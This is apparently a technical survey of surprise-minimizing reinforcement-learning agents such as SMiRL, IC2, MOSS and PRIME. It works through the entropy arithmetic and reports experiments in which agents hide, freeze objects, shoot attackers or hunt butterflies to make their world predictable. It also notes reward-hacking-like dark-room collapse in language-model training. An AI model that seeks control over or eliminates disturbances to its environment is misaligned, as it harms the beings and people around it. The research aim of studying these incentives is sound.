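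An agent rewarded for next-step prediction gains nothing by interfering with the cycling object, because the first sighting carries 2 bits of surprise whatever the agent does. If interfering takes any effort, the agent leaves the object alone. An agent rewarded for visiting few world states reduces its surprise from 40 bits to 11.4 by stopping the object. A train that passes at 3:07 every night is also a cycling object. Someone who only wanted to predict the train would learn the timetable, but someone who wanted the world to pass through fewer states would have a reason to cancel it.

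Rhinehart and colleagues make a similar comparison, which matches the arithmetic, using an imaginary landscape with trees, a goat and changing weather. An agent that minimizes the entropy of its next observation looks for a spot where little varies, which only requires it to avoid things. An agent that minimizes the uncertainty of its beliefs about the landscape finds the goat and watches the changes it can predict, without resisting them. An agent that minimizes the entropy of the states it believes the world has visited builds a fence around the goat, and later a house to keep out the weather.

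Adding belief is useful because an agent that can't see the object can be penalized for the object's movements only if it keeps track of what the object might be doing. In the example, an agent in the closed room has 2 bits of uncertainty about the object at each of the 19 steps after it enters, or 38 bits in all. An agent that keeps watching has no uncertainty once it has looked, even if the object jumps at random, so a reward for certainty alone would not give it a reason to stop the object. An agent whose model doesn't include the object would also have no uncertainty about it in the closed room. Rhinehart's group notes that its own method gives the agent an incentive to control things outside its view only if the agent's model represents them.

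The result also depends on whether surprise is measured within each episode or across many. If the agent freezes the object wherever it happens to be, the object is equally likely to end up in any of the four cells. Pooled over many episodes, its position has an entropy of 2 bits, the same as if the agent had left it alone. An agent scored on this pooled distribution gains nothing from stopping the object unless it always stops it in the same cell, which might mean waiting for the object to get there. SMiRL fits a new model in each episode, so the agent can reduce surprise by stopping the object in any cell.

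### How far ahead the agent looks

In the example so far, walking up to the object was no more surprising than watching it, so stopping it reduced surprise immediately. Gaining control is often more surprising at first. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot that builds a shelter against changeable weather. Building exposes the robot to unfamiliar states, and the benefit comes later, when it can sit inside.

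Suppose the agent has nowhere to hide and stopping the object produces 15 bits of surprise, all on the first step, perhaps because the agent has to knock over some shelves to reach it. Watching produces 2 bits per step, which comes to 14 bits over 7 steps and 16 over 8. The agent should therefore watch if the episode lasts 7 steps or fewer and stop the object if it lasts longer.

The calculation also depends on how strong the disturbance is. If the object mostly sits still and watching it adds only 0.5 bits of surprise per step, stopping it lowers total surprise only after 30 steps.

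A discount factor γ shortens the agent's horizon by making each step count γ times as much as the step before. An endless series of 2-bit surprises then has a total weight of 2/(1 − γ) bits. With γ = 0.8 the total is 10 bits, less than the 15 bits of surprise from stopping the object, so the agent never stops it. With γ = 0.9 the total is 20 bits, and stopping the object gives less total surprise in episodes of at least 14 steps. With γ = 0.99 the total is 200 bits and the minimum is 8 steps, the same as without discounting. Stopping the object can be the better choice only if γ is above 13/15, or about 0.87. Rhinehart and colleagues used a factor of 0.99 and episodes of 100 to 500 steps, which would favor control in this example.

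Discounting also limits the argument about leaky rooms. When both agents discount the future by a factor γ, stopping the object beats hiding only if the leak is larger than 2(1 − γ²) bits per step, which is about 0.04 bits for γ = 0.99 and 0.38 bits for γ = 0.9. With a leak of 0.1 bits per step, for example, an agent with γ = 0.9 would stay hidden, while one with γ = 0.99 would come out and stop the object.

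Designers can also remove the early penalty for surprise. Fickinger's group scored the surprise-minimizing policy only on the second half of each of its turns, so that it could take actions that are surprising at first but reduce entropy in the long run. Under that rule, an agent could knock over the shelves without penalty as long as it finished before scoring began. This is a reasonable engineering choice, but it makes the agent seek control more readily than the objective alone would suggest.

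Having to learn, by contrast, reduces the advantage of control over watching. The calculations so far assume the agent knows that a frozen object stays where it is. Suppose instead that it counts how often it has seen each of five sights (the object in each of the four cells, or a blank wall), starting with one imaginary sighting of each, and uses the proportions as probabilities. For the randomly jumping object over 20 steps, total surprise is then 46.8 bits for watching, 17.7 for hiding and 21.9 for stopping the object. The ranking is the same as before, but the advantage of stopping over watching falls from 34 bits to about 25, because the frozen object keeps surprising the agent until its counts reflect that the object stays put. If freezing the object also causes a lot of surprise at the start, an agent that learns this way will take longer to make up for it.

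### Observation entropy and state entropy

The calculations with four cells are a special case of a general relation between the entropy of what an agent observes and the entropy of the world. Let d(s) be the share of time the world spends in state s, and let p(o|s) be the probability that the agent observes o when the world is in state s. A state may produce several different observations, for instance because a lamp flickers. A state's observation noise is the spread of the observations it produces.

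Fickinger and colleagues derive the relation under an assumption called disjointness, which requires that no two states can ever produce the same observation. Any observation o then comes from exactly one state s, and the share of time the agent spends observing o is

d(o) = d(s) × p(o|s)

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum:

−log₂ d(o) = −log₂ d(s) − log₂ p(o|s)

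Averaging this over everything the agent observes gives

H(O) = H(S) + H(O|S)

where H(O) is the entropy of the observations, H(S) is the entropy of the states and H(O|S) is the average observation noise. Observation entropy equals state entropy plus average noise. The weights used in the average don't matter as long as they are the same on both sides, so the relation also holds if early steps count for more.

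Suppose the agent can always see the jumping object, and the object carries a lamp that flashes red or blue at random. The object's cell has an entropy of 2 bits and the color adds 1 bit of noise, so the observations have an entropy of 3 bits. Freezing the object leaves only the lamp's 1 bit. If one of the cells has a cover that hides the lamp's color but not the object, the agent does best to freeze the object there, which brings the entropy to zero. In general, an agent that minimizes observation entropy should keep the world permanently in the state with the least noise, if it can reach it. Fickinger and colleagues call that state a dark room.

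The same equation explains the noisy TV. An agent that *maximizes* observation entropy, and can freely choose how often it visits each state, should divide its time among the states in proportion to 2^n, where n is a state's noise in bits. A state with 10 bits of noise would get 1,024 times as many visits as one with none.

Disjointness is a strong assumption, and closing the door breaks it. Behind the door the agent sees the same blank wall whether the object is in cell 1 or cell 4, so four states produce a single observation. The general relation has one more term:

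H(O) = H(S) + H(O|S) − H(S|O)

The extra term, H(S|O), is the uncertainty about the state that remains after the agent observes. The equation follows from writing the joint entropy of states and observations in two ways, as the entropy of the states plus the noise or as the entropy of the observations plus the remaining uncertainty. Disjointness makes H(S|O) zero, because every observation then identifies the state. For the agent in the room, H(O) is 0, H(S) is 2 bits, the noise is 0 and H(S|O) is 2 bits. The equation holds, but the agent learns nothing about the object from its observations.

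Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs*, study agents that see the world only partly and try to make its states as varied as possible. They prove that state entropy is at least observation entropy minus the average noise, which follows from the equation because the remaining uncertainty can't be negative. This helps an explorer, since varied observations with little noise guarantee varied states. It doesn't help an agent that minimizes surprise, which would need an upper bound on state entropy rather than a lower one. Zamboni and colleagues also note that, in general, the two entropies can differ by as much as the logarithm of the number of states or observations, whichever is larger. With four cells and one blank view, that is 2 bits, and the agent in the closed room reaches this limit.

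Changing what counts as a state restores disjointness in the example. Suppose the only states are "agent outside" and "agent in the room", and the object's jumps are treated as observation noise. The blank wall then appears only in the room and the object only outside, so every observation identifies its state. Being outside has 2 bits of noise and being in the room has none, so hiding is optimal according to the simple equation. This is close to how Fickinger and colleagues use the framework, since their noise represents things the agent can't control. But the result then depends on how the designer classifies the object's movement. Hiding leaves the world's states perfectly orderly if the movement is noise, but doesn't reduce the disorder if the movement is part of the state.

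### Whether quiet senses mean a quiet world

Friston has argued that an agent can keep the entropy of the world's states low by keeping its sensory entropy low. *Approximate Bayesian inference as a gauge theory* (2017) holds that a system that bounds its sensory entropy also bounds the entropy of its environment. If this were true in general, hiding would be impossible, because an agent could not make its sensations predictable while its environment stayed unpredictable.

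*Deep Active Inference* (2017) argues that animals whose sense organs represented the relevant physical states badly would not survive for long, so one can assume that the link between states and sensations is roughly constant. The entropy of the states is then at most the entropy of the sensations plus a constant.

A temperature gauge illustrates the argument. Suppose the needle moves 4 millimeters for each degree. The needle's positions in millimeters are spread four times as widely as the temperatures in degrees, so their entropy is 2 bits higher. As long as the gauge stays the same, the only way to steady the needle is to steady the temperature. If someone adjusts the gauge so that the needle moves only 1 millimeter per degree, the entropy of the needle's positions falls by 2 bits, even though the temperature varies as much as before. Disconnecting the gauge stops the needle altogether,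 also without steadying the temperature.

Rhinehart and colleagues object that Friston's proof assumes a diffeomorphism between states and observations, meaning a smooth one-to-one correspondence with a smooth inverse. No real agent meets this condition, because none can perceive anything beyond the reach of its senses. An agent that can turn its head or close a door chooses which states its senses respond to, so the supposedly constant term depends on what the agent does.

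The objection defeats the claim about the environment, but a narrower version of the claim survives. *Deep Active Inference* is mainly about how an agent keeps its physiological variables within limits. An animal can't easily look away from its own temperature or hunger, and natural selection has probably kept the senses that report them fairly reliable, so steady sensations are reasonable evidence of a steady body. *Deep Active Inference* also notes that more general versions of active inference can relax the assumption that the link between states and sensations is constant. The bound guarantees nothing about an object on the far side of a door.

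Friston could also repeat his answer to the dark room problem, that surprise depends on what the agent expects. Suppose the agent has a fixed model that assigns probability 1/2 to seeing the object in cell 1, 1/4 to cell 2, 1/8 to cell 3, and 1/16 each to cell 4 and the blank wall. Watching now produces an average of 2.5 bits of surprise per step, or 50 bits over 20 steps. Hiding produces 78.5 bits, because the agent gets 4 bits of surprise each time it sees the blank wall. Freezing the object in whatever cell it occupies produces 50 bits on average, the same as watching. But if the agent gets within reach of the object and waits to freeze it until it lands in cell 1, the average total is about 29 bits.

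So even a measure based only on observations can favor a very specific kind of control if the model contains a fixed expectation about the object. This expectation plays the same role as the state of the world in the earlier calculation. An agent that learns its model from its own recent experience would come to expect the blank wall instead.

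## Simulated agents that see their whole world

An agent that sees its whole world gains nothing by closing a door, because whatever happens on the other side still counts toward its surprise. SMiRL assumes such an agent, so its experiments are a natural first test of whether a reward for predictability leads to control. Berseth and colleagues released the method in December 2019 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2021. Much of the later work on surprise-minimizing agents uses SMiRL's reward or test environments.

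### The algorithm

A SMiRL agent learns at two speeds. Its model of which states are normal starts afresh in every episode, while its policy improves over thousands of episodes. Within an episode, the program repeats four steps:

1. The agent chooses an action, and the world moves to a new state s.
2. The program looks up p(s), the probability that the current model gives to that state.
3. The agent receives log p(s) as its reward.
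4. The program adds s to its record of the episode and refits the model to the whole record.

An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then uses the rewards to adjust the policy.

The models are simple. For a Tetris board, the program can record how often each square has been filled and treat the squares as independent, so that the board's total surprise is the sum of the surprises of its squares. If a square has been empty on 19 of 20 steps, finding it empty again carries 0.07 bits of surprise and finding it filled carries 4.3 bits. For camera images, the program can fit a bell curve to each pixel's values. When raw pixels are a poor basis for measuring surprise, Berseth and colleagues first compress the image with a neural network and fit the model to the result.

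Along with the current state, the policy receives the model's parameters and the number of steps so far, because the reward depends on both. Suppose an agent stands in a doorway between a red room and a blue one. In one episode it has seen red on 8 of 10 steps, so another red view carries 0.3 bits of surprise and a blue one 2.3 bits. In another episode it has seen blue on 8 of 10 steps, so the values are swapped. The better move differs between the two episodes, but the doorway looks the same, so a policy that saw only the doorway could not tell which episode it was in.

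The step count matters because proportions alone don't determine how fast the model will change. An agent that has seen red on 8 of 10 steps and one that has seen it on 80 of 100 have the same model, but one blue view lowers the share of red to 73% for the first and 79% for the second. With the count, the policy can account for how quickly the model will adapt. There are therefore two ways to earn reward: stay among familiar states, or move somewhere steadier and let the model adapt to it.

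Hugessen and colleagues write the bound on entropy as a sum over the steps of an episode:

Σ H(s_t) ≤ Σ E[−log p_{t−1}(s_t)]

The right side uses the model from one step earlier, and the two sides differ at each step by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and that model. Because the model depends on the episode's history, the right side bounds the entropy of the next state given that history, not the entropy of states pooled over many episodes.

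### What the agents learned

Berseth and colleagues deliberately chose unstable environments. They compared SMiRL with two curiosity methods and with an agent trained directly on the task score, which serves as a rough ceiling. The first curiosity method, ICM, is the prediction-error reward of Pathak's group. The second, random network distillation (RND), rewards the agent for reaching states where it can't yet predict the output of a fixed random network. The SMiRL agents never received the task scores as a reward.

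In Tetris, pieces pile up unless the player clears rows, and every untidy pile is a new arrangement. Clearing rows returns the board to arrangements the model has seen before. According to Robohub's *emergent behavior by minimizing chaos*, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly after 2,000 epochs, with no deaths, matching the agent trained on the score. ICM created more and more distinct patterns of blocks instead of clearing them, and its score fell as training went on.

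Two tasks come from the shooting game Doom. In TakeCover, monsters keep appearing and throwing fireballs, and the measure is how much damage the agent takes. The SMiRL agent learned to dodge. In DefendTheLine, where the player has a gun, it learned to shoot the attackers.

Three tasks tested whether a simulated humanoid could stay on its feet, measured by the share of episodes without a fall. In the cliff task, the humanoid starts out sliding toward an edge, and the SMiRL agent learned to brace against the ground and stop short. In the treadmill task, it stands on a small platform that moves backward at one meter per second, and the agent learned to jump forward to stay on. In the pedestal task, random forces push it and objects fly at it, and the agent learned to keep its balance. The ICM agents jumped off the cliff and rolled around on the treadmill, because there are many more ways to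 fall than to stand.

The haunted house task most resembles the dark room. Enemies chase the agent through hallways, and the far side of the map has a room they can't enter. The doors on the way are in different places in each episode, so the journey is more surprising than staying put, but the trained agent makes it anyway. This is the paper's best evidence that the method can train an agent to accept surprise now for less of it later, which a policy that only compared the next few states would not do.

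The behaviors fall into three groups, to which the table adds the butterfly field that Hugessen's group built later.

| Task | Disturbance | What the agent did | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haunted house | Pursuing enemies | Went to a room they can't enter | Hiding |
| Doom, TakeCover | Fireballs | Dodged | Hiding |
| Tetris | Falling pieces | Cleared rows | Holding steady |
| Cliff | A slide toward the edge | Braced against the ground | Holding steady |
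| Treadmill | A moving platform | Jumped forward | Holding steady |
| Pedestal | Pushes and thrown objects | Kept its balance | Holding steady |
| Doom, DefendTheLine | Attackers | Shot them | Removing the source |
| Butterflies | Random flight | Caught them | Removing the source |

The behaviors in this table mostly reflect what each task allowed, rather than what surprise minimizers prefer. In the standard version of TakeCover the player can only step left or right, and in the standard version of DefendTheLine it can only turn and shoot. The haunted house has a refuge and no weapon, and the butterfly field has no refuge. None of these agents had to choose between a safe room and a gun, so the experiments show that agents trained on this reward will use whichever response works, but give little evidence about which they would use if several did.

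The scores don't separate mastery of a skill from domination either. Clearing rows in Tetris looks like mastery and shooting everything that moves looks like domination, but each raises the score in its own game and makes the screen more regular. The monsters are also scripts with no interests or purposes of their own, so these games can't show whether an agent would treat a being that has them any differently from a block.

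The haunted house doesn't quite fit the case of an agent that sees everything. Reaching the room can lower the agent's surprise only if the enemies drop out of its view or move less once they can't reach it. To the extent that they drop out of view, this agent resembles the ones that can look away.

### The entropy gap

Whether SMiRL works in an environment depends on what happens there when actions are random. Berseth and colleagues measure this by taking the entropy of the states a competent player visits and subtracting the entropy of the states visited under random actions. The difference is −10.4 in Tetris, because good play is much more orderly than random play. It is +14.3 in Berzerk, an Atari game in which the player runs from room to room among hostile robots, probably because a good player survives to see more rooms while a bad one keeps dying in the first.

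A negative gap means the environment is unstable and keeping order takes skill. A positive gap means that playing well makes the world more varied, so a reward for low surprise conflicts with scoring well. Berseth and colleagues concede that SMiRL should therefore do poorly on most Atari games. This limits what its successes show. SMiRL plays Tetris well because the game rewards keeping the board clear.

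The gap depends on someone's idea of competent play, so it predicts whether surprise minimization will produce a high score, not whether the agent will seek control. In a game where winning requires variety, an agent might still find a way to freeze its surroundings, but this would show up only as a low score.

Later results support the concession. Hugessen and colleagues trained a surprise-minimizing agent on the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken has to cross a busy road, and the agent scored zero. They also tested agents on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. In Seaquest and Space Invaders, the agent trained on the game's own reward had about the same entropy as the random agent, so neither raising nor lowering entropy was a guide to playing well.

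### Steering with preloaded states

Berseth and colleagues showed that a designer can load the model with chosen states before the episode begins, and the agent then works to bring those states about. When they preloaded an example arrangement of blocks in Tetris, the agent learned to build boards that resembled it. The reward is still the same, but the designer now decides which states count as unsurprising.

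Suppose, for example, that the program preloads 100 boards and a certain square is filled in 90 of them. At the start, a filled square carries 0.15 bits of surprise and an empty one carries 3.3, so the agent has a good reason to fill it. But the model keeps learning. If the square stays empty for 300 steps, the record contains 90 filled squares out of 400. An empty square then carries 0.4 bits and a filled one carries 2.2, so the agent has a reason to keep it empty.

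A preloaded state therefore acts as a set point that fades faster when the designer loads fewer copies relative to the length of the episode. A million copies would make it practically fixed, like the expectations that Friston uses to explain why animals leave dark rooms. With few copies, the agent can settle for whatever it finds, provided it can tolerate high surprise at the start. This fading might appeal to someone who wants a modest machine, since the agent would adapt to a changed world instead of resisting the change indefinitely.

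### Butterflies and mazes

The maze and the butterfly field that Hugessen and colleagues built in 2024 each come in two sizes, 10 by 10 and 32 by 32 cells, and the agent sees every cell. Episodes last 100 steps in the small worlds, 250 in the large maze and 500 in the large butterfly field. The model counts how often each kind of object has occupied each cell. All the agents learned with the same algorithm for 10 million steps, and the results are averages over five training runs that differ only in their random numbers.

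The surprise-minimizing agent chased and caught butterflies. A free butterfly keeps turning up in cells where one has rarely appeared. Once it is caught, every cell stays empty, which the model soon learns to predict. In the maze, where nothing moves except the agent, it learned to stand still under the same reward.

Reversing the sign of the reward reversed both results. The surprise-*maximizing* agent found the maze's exit, and in the butterfly environment it learned to avoid catching butterflies, because a free butterfly is a source of surprise. Of the two rewards, only the one for surprise gave the agent a reason to leave other moving things free, and that reason depended on their movement being surprising. It would presumably not apply to a butterfly that sat still.

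The standing-still result also appears well outside toy grids. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) trained language models on multi-step tasks and, because success was rarely rewarded, tried to speed up learning by adding a reward at each step for correctly predicting the next observation. At every model size and every fixed weight on the extra reward, training eventually produced a dark room. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, models with 4 and 8 billion parameters improved at first, but never beat the baseline trained without the extra reward. They then collapsed, and no intervention recovered them. The only schedule that avoided the collapse withdrew the extra reward during the early improvement. These models are small by 2026 standards, but within that range scale alone did not prevent the collapse, even though larger models reached higher early peaks.

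An attempt to make an agent cautious with a SMiRL reward had less effect. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) compares real mice with learning agents that have to deal with a predator. Its agent, TD-MPC2, plans with a learned model of its world. Adding the SMiRL reward was supposed to make it wait and watch as a mouse would, but its routes stayed largely the same. The paper attributes this to SMiRL penalizing surprise in every transition, whether or not it involves danger. However, the printed reward formula is −log p, which would reward surprise, although the text describes a penalty. If the code uses the same sign, the experiment did not test a penalty on surprise.

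Small choices in how the reward is calculated can decide what an agent learns. When each square is either filled or empty, the reward, log p, is never positive, so each step earns a penalty or, at best, zero. Suppose a Tetris agent collects 5 bits of surprise per step and losing ends the episode. It accumulates 1,000 bits by surviving for 200 steps but only 100 by losing after 20, so the unadjusted reward favors losing quickly. Hugessen and colleagues subtract a running average from the reward and divide by its spread before training on it, so an ordinary step earns about zero and a less surprising one earns a positive reward. This adjustment is part of what makes survival rewarding, and it comes from the training method rather than the theory of surprise.

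In the Tetris experiments, the agent rewarded for low surprise reliably lasted the full 200 steps, and it learned better than an agent trained on the game's own reward. The game's reward was a penalty for losing and zero at all other times, so it gave much less guidance. The result is therefore a little less remarkable than it seems, since almost any sensible reward given at every step might beat one that arrives only at the end.

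### Agents that choose a direction

If low surprise suits some worlds and high surprise suits others, an agent could try both and keep whichever works better. The surprise-adaptive agent of Hugessen and colleagues picks one of the two rewards at the start of each episode and trains on it for that episode. This choice is a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), where a gambler has to find the best machine without wasting too many coins on the others.

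To learn which reward is better, the bandit needs a measure of success that does not depend on a task score. The one they chose is

f = |H − H_rand| / H_rand

where H is the entropy of the states in the episode just finished and H_rand is the entropy produced by an agent acting at random. A random agent takes no account of what happens, so a large difference from it is a sign of influence over how disorderly the world becomes. The measure ignores the direction of the difference.

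Suppose the random agent's states have an entropy of 50 bits. If minimizing surprise lowers this to 20, f is 0.6, and if maximizing raises it to 60, f is 0.2. The bandit favors minimizing but adds a bonus to each option, which is larger for the one it has tried less often. After 100 episodes, 90 of them spent minimizing, the standard bonus is 0.23 for minimizing and 0.68 for maximizing. The totals are 0.83 and 0.88, so the next episode goes to maximizing, in case the early results were misleading. Each further trial of maximizing shrinks its bonus, and minimizing soon leads again.

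In the maze, the agent settled on maximizing entropy and found the exit. In the large butterfly field, it settled on minimizing entropy and caught more than half of the butterflies. In the small field, it did the opposite and learned to avoid them. Even the random agent caught most of the butterflies there, because they are easy to bump into on a small grid, so catching them made little difference to the entropy.

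Further runs on the large grid, with different numbers of butterflies, gave the same pattern. With a great many butterflies, the random agent caught a lot by accident, and the adaptive agent learned to avoid them. With very few, the random agent caught hardly any, and the adaptive agent hunted down nearly all of them. At numbers in between, the adaptive agent oscillated. The butterflies' fate depended on what would have happened to them by chance, because the measure rewards a departure from chance. This is worrying if one imagines something other than butterflies, because removing the few survivors in a sparse field would make the most difference.

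The adaptive agent did about as well as one trained on the score in MinAtar's version of Freeway, and somewhat better than the surprise-maximizing agent in the full Atari game. But it is closer to a pure control-seeker than SMiRL is, because it is designed to make as large a difference as possible to the disorder around it. It looks for ways to increase the disorder in a calm world, which SMiRL would leave alone.

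### Two sets of skills

Two years earlier, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022) had used the same idea in *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, but with the switching done on a fixed schedule. They give the example of a butler robot that does dull chores most days and occasionally has to put out a fire, so nobody can know in advance whether its world is stable. Adding the rewards for seeking and avoiding surprise doesn't help, because they are opposites and the sum favors whichever has more weight.

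Their solution, MOSS, uses skills. A skill is the ordinary policy with a list of numbers fed in alongside the state, and the same network behaves differently when the numbers change. MOSS uses numbers between 0 and 1 for skills that maximize surprise and numbers between −1 and 0 for skills that minimize it. The agent spends the first half of every episode on a maximizing skill and the second half on a minimizing one.

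MOSS also measures surprise differently from SMiRL. For each transition from one state to the next, it finds the most similar transitions in a sample of stored experience and computes log(1 + d), where d is the average distance to them. A nearly repeated transition with d = 0.1 gives about 0.1, and an unusual one with d = 3 gives about 1.4. The reward is this number in the first half of the episode and its negative in the second half.

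Zhao and colleagues tested MOSS on 12 tasks for a simulated two-legged walker, four-legged robot and robot arm. Each agent trained for 2 million steps without a task, then for 100,000 steps on the task itself, with 12 seeds per task. On their main average, MOSS beat the next best method by 6%. That method was CIC, the surprise maximizer they had built MOSS on. Nearly all of the clear gains came from the four-legged robot, which scored 911 at standing and 635 at walking with MOSS, compared with 717 and 460 with CIC. The two methods were close for the walker and the arm. The adversarial pair of policies from Fickinger and colleagues, an earlier way of combining the two aims, did worse than MOSS on 11 of the 12 tasks.

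On the walker tasks, MOSS performed poorly when both rewards had to share one set of skills instead of having separate sets, and so did an agent that only minimized surprise. Adding random noise to 30% of the actions lowered CIC's scores but barely changed those of MOSS.

The most telling comparison for surprise minimization is in Doom, where monsters cause plenty of disturbance and minimizing should work best. Even there, MOSS, which spends half of each episode maximizing surprise, was better preparation than minimizing surprise throughout. It scored 510 on DefendTheLine against 462 for the purely minimizing agent, and about 63,500 on TakeCover against 51,800. Berseth and colleagues had tried a milder version, in which the agent sought novelty relative to all its past experience but familiarity within the current episode, and found that it helped only in some cases.

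These scores are measured after the agent has trained on the task, so they show how good a start the skills provide. They can't show what a robot does with its minimizing skills when left to itself, which is what matters for control. Zhao and colleagues warn that nothing stops such an agent from damaging itself or property around it, and they attribute this danger to rewards for exploring, which make an agent unpredictable. The butterfly field suggests that minimizing surprise may be risky too.

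### One reward for both directions

Each time the agent switches rewards, its estimates of what its actions are worth go out of date, even if the world has stayed the same. In July 2026, Furutanpey and Dustdar proposed a method called PRIME that avoids this by deriving both kinds of behavior from a single reward. The reward keeps one part of expected free energy, the information an agent expects to gain about how the world works, and adds a penalty for noise that learning can't remove.

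Suppose an agent is in a room with a lever, a lamp and a white wall. The lever turns on a light that is either always red or always blue, but the agent doesn't know which. The agent does know that the lamp flashes red or blue at random. The light and the lamp each have 1 bit of expected surprise, and the wall has none. Pulling the lever once removes all of the light's surprise, but nothing the agent does can remove the lamp's. If the reward is the removable surprise minus 0.5 times the unremovable surprise, the lever scores 1, the wall 0 and the lamp −0.5, so the agent pulls the lever. After that the lever also scores 0, so the same reward that made the agent seek surprise now only makes it avoid the lamp.

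The working program counts how often the agent has taken an action in a given situation, rather than calculating information directly. It gives the agent a bonus that falls as the count rises, from about 0.23 for a first try to 0.004 after 99 tries, before scaling. In the butterfly field, Furutanpey and Dustdar define a situation by the agent's position and the number of butterflies still alive. They leave out where the butterflies are, reasoning that the agent can't learn anything from random flight.

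They tested it on the small versions of both grids, with six butterflies and 15 seeds:

| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best 20-episode average | Maze, best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the center and stays | 2.45 | – | – |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 3.94 | 0.01 |
| RND | 3.26 | 4.32 | 1.00 |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 5.01 | 0.79 |
| Trained on the task score | 4.11 | 5.66 | 0.93 |

The top row shows a policy that ignores butterflies and waits for them to fly into it. Averaged over training, SMiRL caught only about a quarter of a butterfly more than this policy. It did better in its best stretches, but results on a grid this size are weak evidence that SMiRL hunts butterflies. Most of the evidence comes from the larger grid used by Hugessen and colleagues.

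PRIME succeeded in both worlds with the same settings, but so did RND, a curiosity method from 2018. PRIME's success rate in the maze then fell to 0.04 by the end of training, and the other agents without a task reward also declined late. Once an agent has nothing left to learn from the maze, it has no reason to visit the exit. Furutanpey and Dustdar left a direct comparison with the surprise-adaptive agent and MOSS for later work.

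The experiment doesn't really test the calm phase either. Butterflies don't come back after the agent catches them, so the noise runs out within the episode and the penalty has little to act on. The agent catches butterflies because each catch changes the number alive, and on a grid of 100 cells with five actions, each new number opens up as many as 500 combinations of cell and action that it may hardly have tried. PRIME clears the field because an emptier field is new to it, whereas SMiRL, when it catches butterflies, does so because an emptier field is easier to predict. An observer who saw only the butterflies disappearing couldn't tell the two agents apart, and PRIME removed more of them in these runs.

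## Simulated agents that can look away

Rhinehart and colleagues built worlds in which the agent sees only what is close by or in front of it, so it can avoid surprise by turning away. An agent that sees the whole butterfly field can't do this. Each world also lets the agent stop whatever is moving, so it can choose between hiding and control. The researchers designed their method, Intrinsic Control via Information Capture (IC2), to make the agent choose control.

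Rhinehart's group took part of the idea from Maxwell's demon, a thought experiment in physics. A tiny doorkeeper watches gas molecules in a divided container and opens the door only to let them collect on one side. Unlike evenly spread gas, the sorted gas can drive a piston. The demon can sort the molecules because it keeps track of them, and the group expected an agent with orderly beliefs about the world to gain control of it in a similar way. They acknowledge treating the connection informally.

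### A model of things out of sight

The IC2 agent receives only camera images. It learns a model that compresses what it has seen into an internal state of 16 variables, each with 16 possible values, and predicts how this state will change after each action. Each new image corrects the prediction. When an object is out of view, no image corrects the agent's belief about it, so the belief becomes less certain with each step.

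This happens only if the model has learned that the object exists, as with the jumping object behind the closed door. An agent trained only in an empty room would have no reason to look for moving things, just as the demon would have no reason to sort molecules it didn't know about.

Rhinehart and colleagues therefore train a separate exploring policy solely to find things that the model gets wrong. They keep seven versions of the part of the model that makes predictions, and reward the exploring policy for reaching situations where the seven disagree. In each round of training, the exploring policy and the controlling policy each play 20 episodes. The model learns from all 40, but the controlling policy learns only from its own 20. The model can therefore learn from the exploring policy's episodes that particles exist, but the controlling policy can't learn from them how to stop the particles.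 Any resulting control still depends partly on exploration that a reward for low surprise would not have produced.

### Four rewards

Let q_t(z) be the probability that the agent's belief at step t gives to the internal state z, and let q̄_t(z) be the average of its beliefs over the episode so far. E is an average over what the agent currently believes. In bits, the four rewards are:

Niche creation = E[log₂ q̄_t(z)]

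Certainty = E[log₂ q_t(z)]

Information gain = E[log₂ q_t(z_t) − log₂ p(z_t|z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})]

IC2 = E[log₂ q̄_t(z) − log₂ q_t(z)]

Niche creation applies SMiRL's reward to beliefs instead of observations. It is high when the agent is sure of the state of the world and the world has been in that state for most of the episode. The certainty reward depends only on how sure the agent is of the current state, so predictable changes don't lower it. Information gain compares the agent's belief with p, the model's prediction from the previous state and the last action. It is high when the agent learns something from an image that it couldn't have predicted.

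IC2 equals niche creation minus certainty. The agent gets the most reward when its belief at each step matches its average belief so far. Subtracting certainty rewards the agent for being unsure, which Rhinehart and colleagues included to encourage exploration. They also tested the sum of niche creation and information gain.

The object that jumps at random among four cells shows how the rewards differ. The table gives the reward per step late in a long episode, when the averages have settled. In the last column, the agent hides and its model doesn't include the object.

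| Reward | Watch | Hide | Stop | Hide, object not in model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niche creation | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Certainty | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Information gain | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IC2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Niche creation + information gain | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Niche creation is the only reward that is higher for stopping the object than for either watching or hiding. Even with this reward, an agent whose model lacks the object does just as well by hiding. With the combined reward, watching earns the same as stopping the object, because the information from each jump offsets the penalty for movement.

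IC2 has a different tie, between an agent that has frozen the object and one that has hidden and completely lost track of it. Both get the same reward, because a belief that is equally vague at every step always matches its own average. Hiding does carry a temporary penalty, since the reward is lower while the belief spreads out after the agent looks away, but the formula alone does not guarantee control.

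### Three worlds

The first world is a grid with two rooms. One is empty, and the other contains particles that move and bounce off the walls. The agent can move, do nothing or tag nearby particles, which freezes them permanently. In the small version, the grid has 5 by 5 cells and two particles, and the agent sees 3 by 3 cells. In the large version, the grid has 15 by 15 cells and five particles, and the agent sees 5 by 5. Episodes last 100 steps.

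In the Doom world, DefendTheCenter, the agent stands at a fixed spot in a circular arena while monsters approach. It sees only part of the arena and can turn left, turn right or shoot. Episodes last 500 steps. In the third world, the agent shares a large three-dimensional room with a bouncing box for 150 steps. The agent can freeze the box from close by, or pin it against a wall by standing next to it.

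Rhinehart and colleagues tested each method after 5 million training steps, recording 50 episodes from each of three seeds. Those 150 episodes per method are enough to measure how each trained policy behaves, but three training runs are few for comparing methods. The researchers also tested a random policy and an "oracle" with privileged information. In the grid and box worlds, the oracle is a script that goes to the nearest moving object and freezes it. In Doom, it is a network trained on the game's score.

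The first table shows how much each agent controlled. The box counts as captured when it is frozen or pinned.

| Agent | Particles frozen, small grid | Particles frozen, large grid | Time box captured | Monsters killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 95% | 58% | 73% | 28.2 |
| Niche creation + information gain | 92% | 67% | 84% | 0.0 |
| Niche creation | 50% | 0% | 39% | 10.0 |
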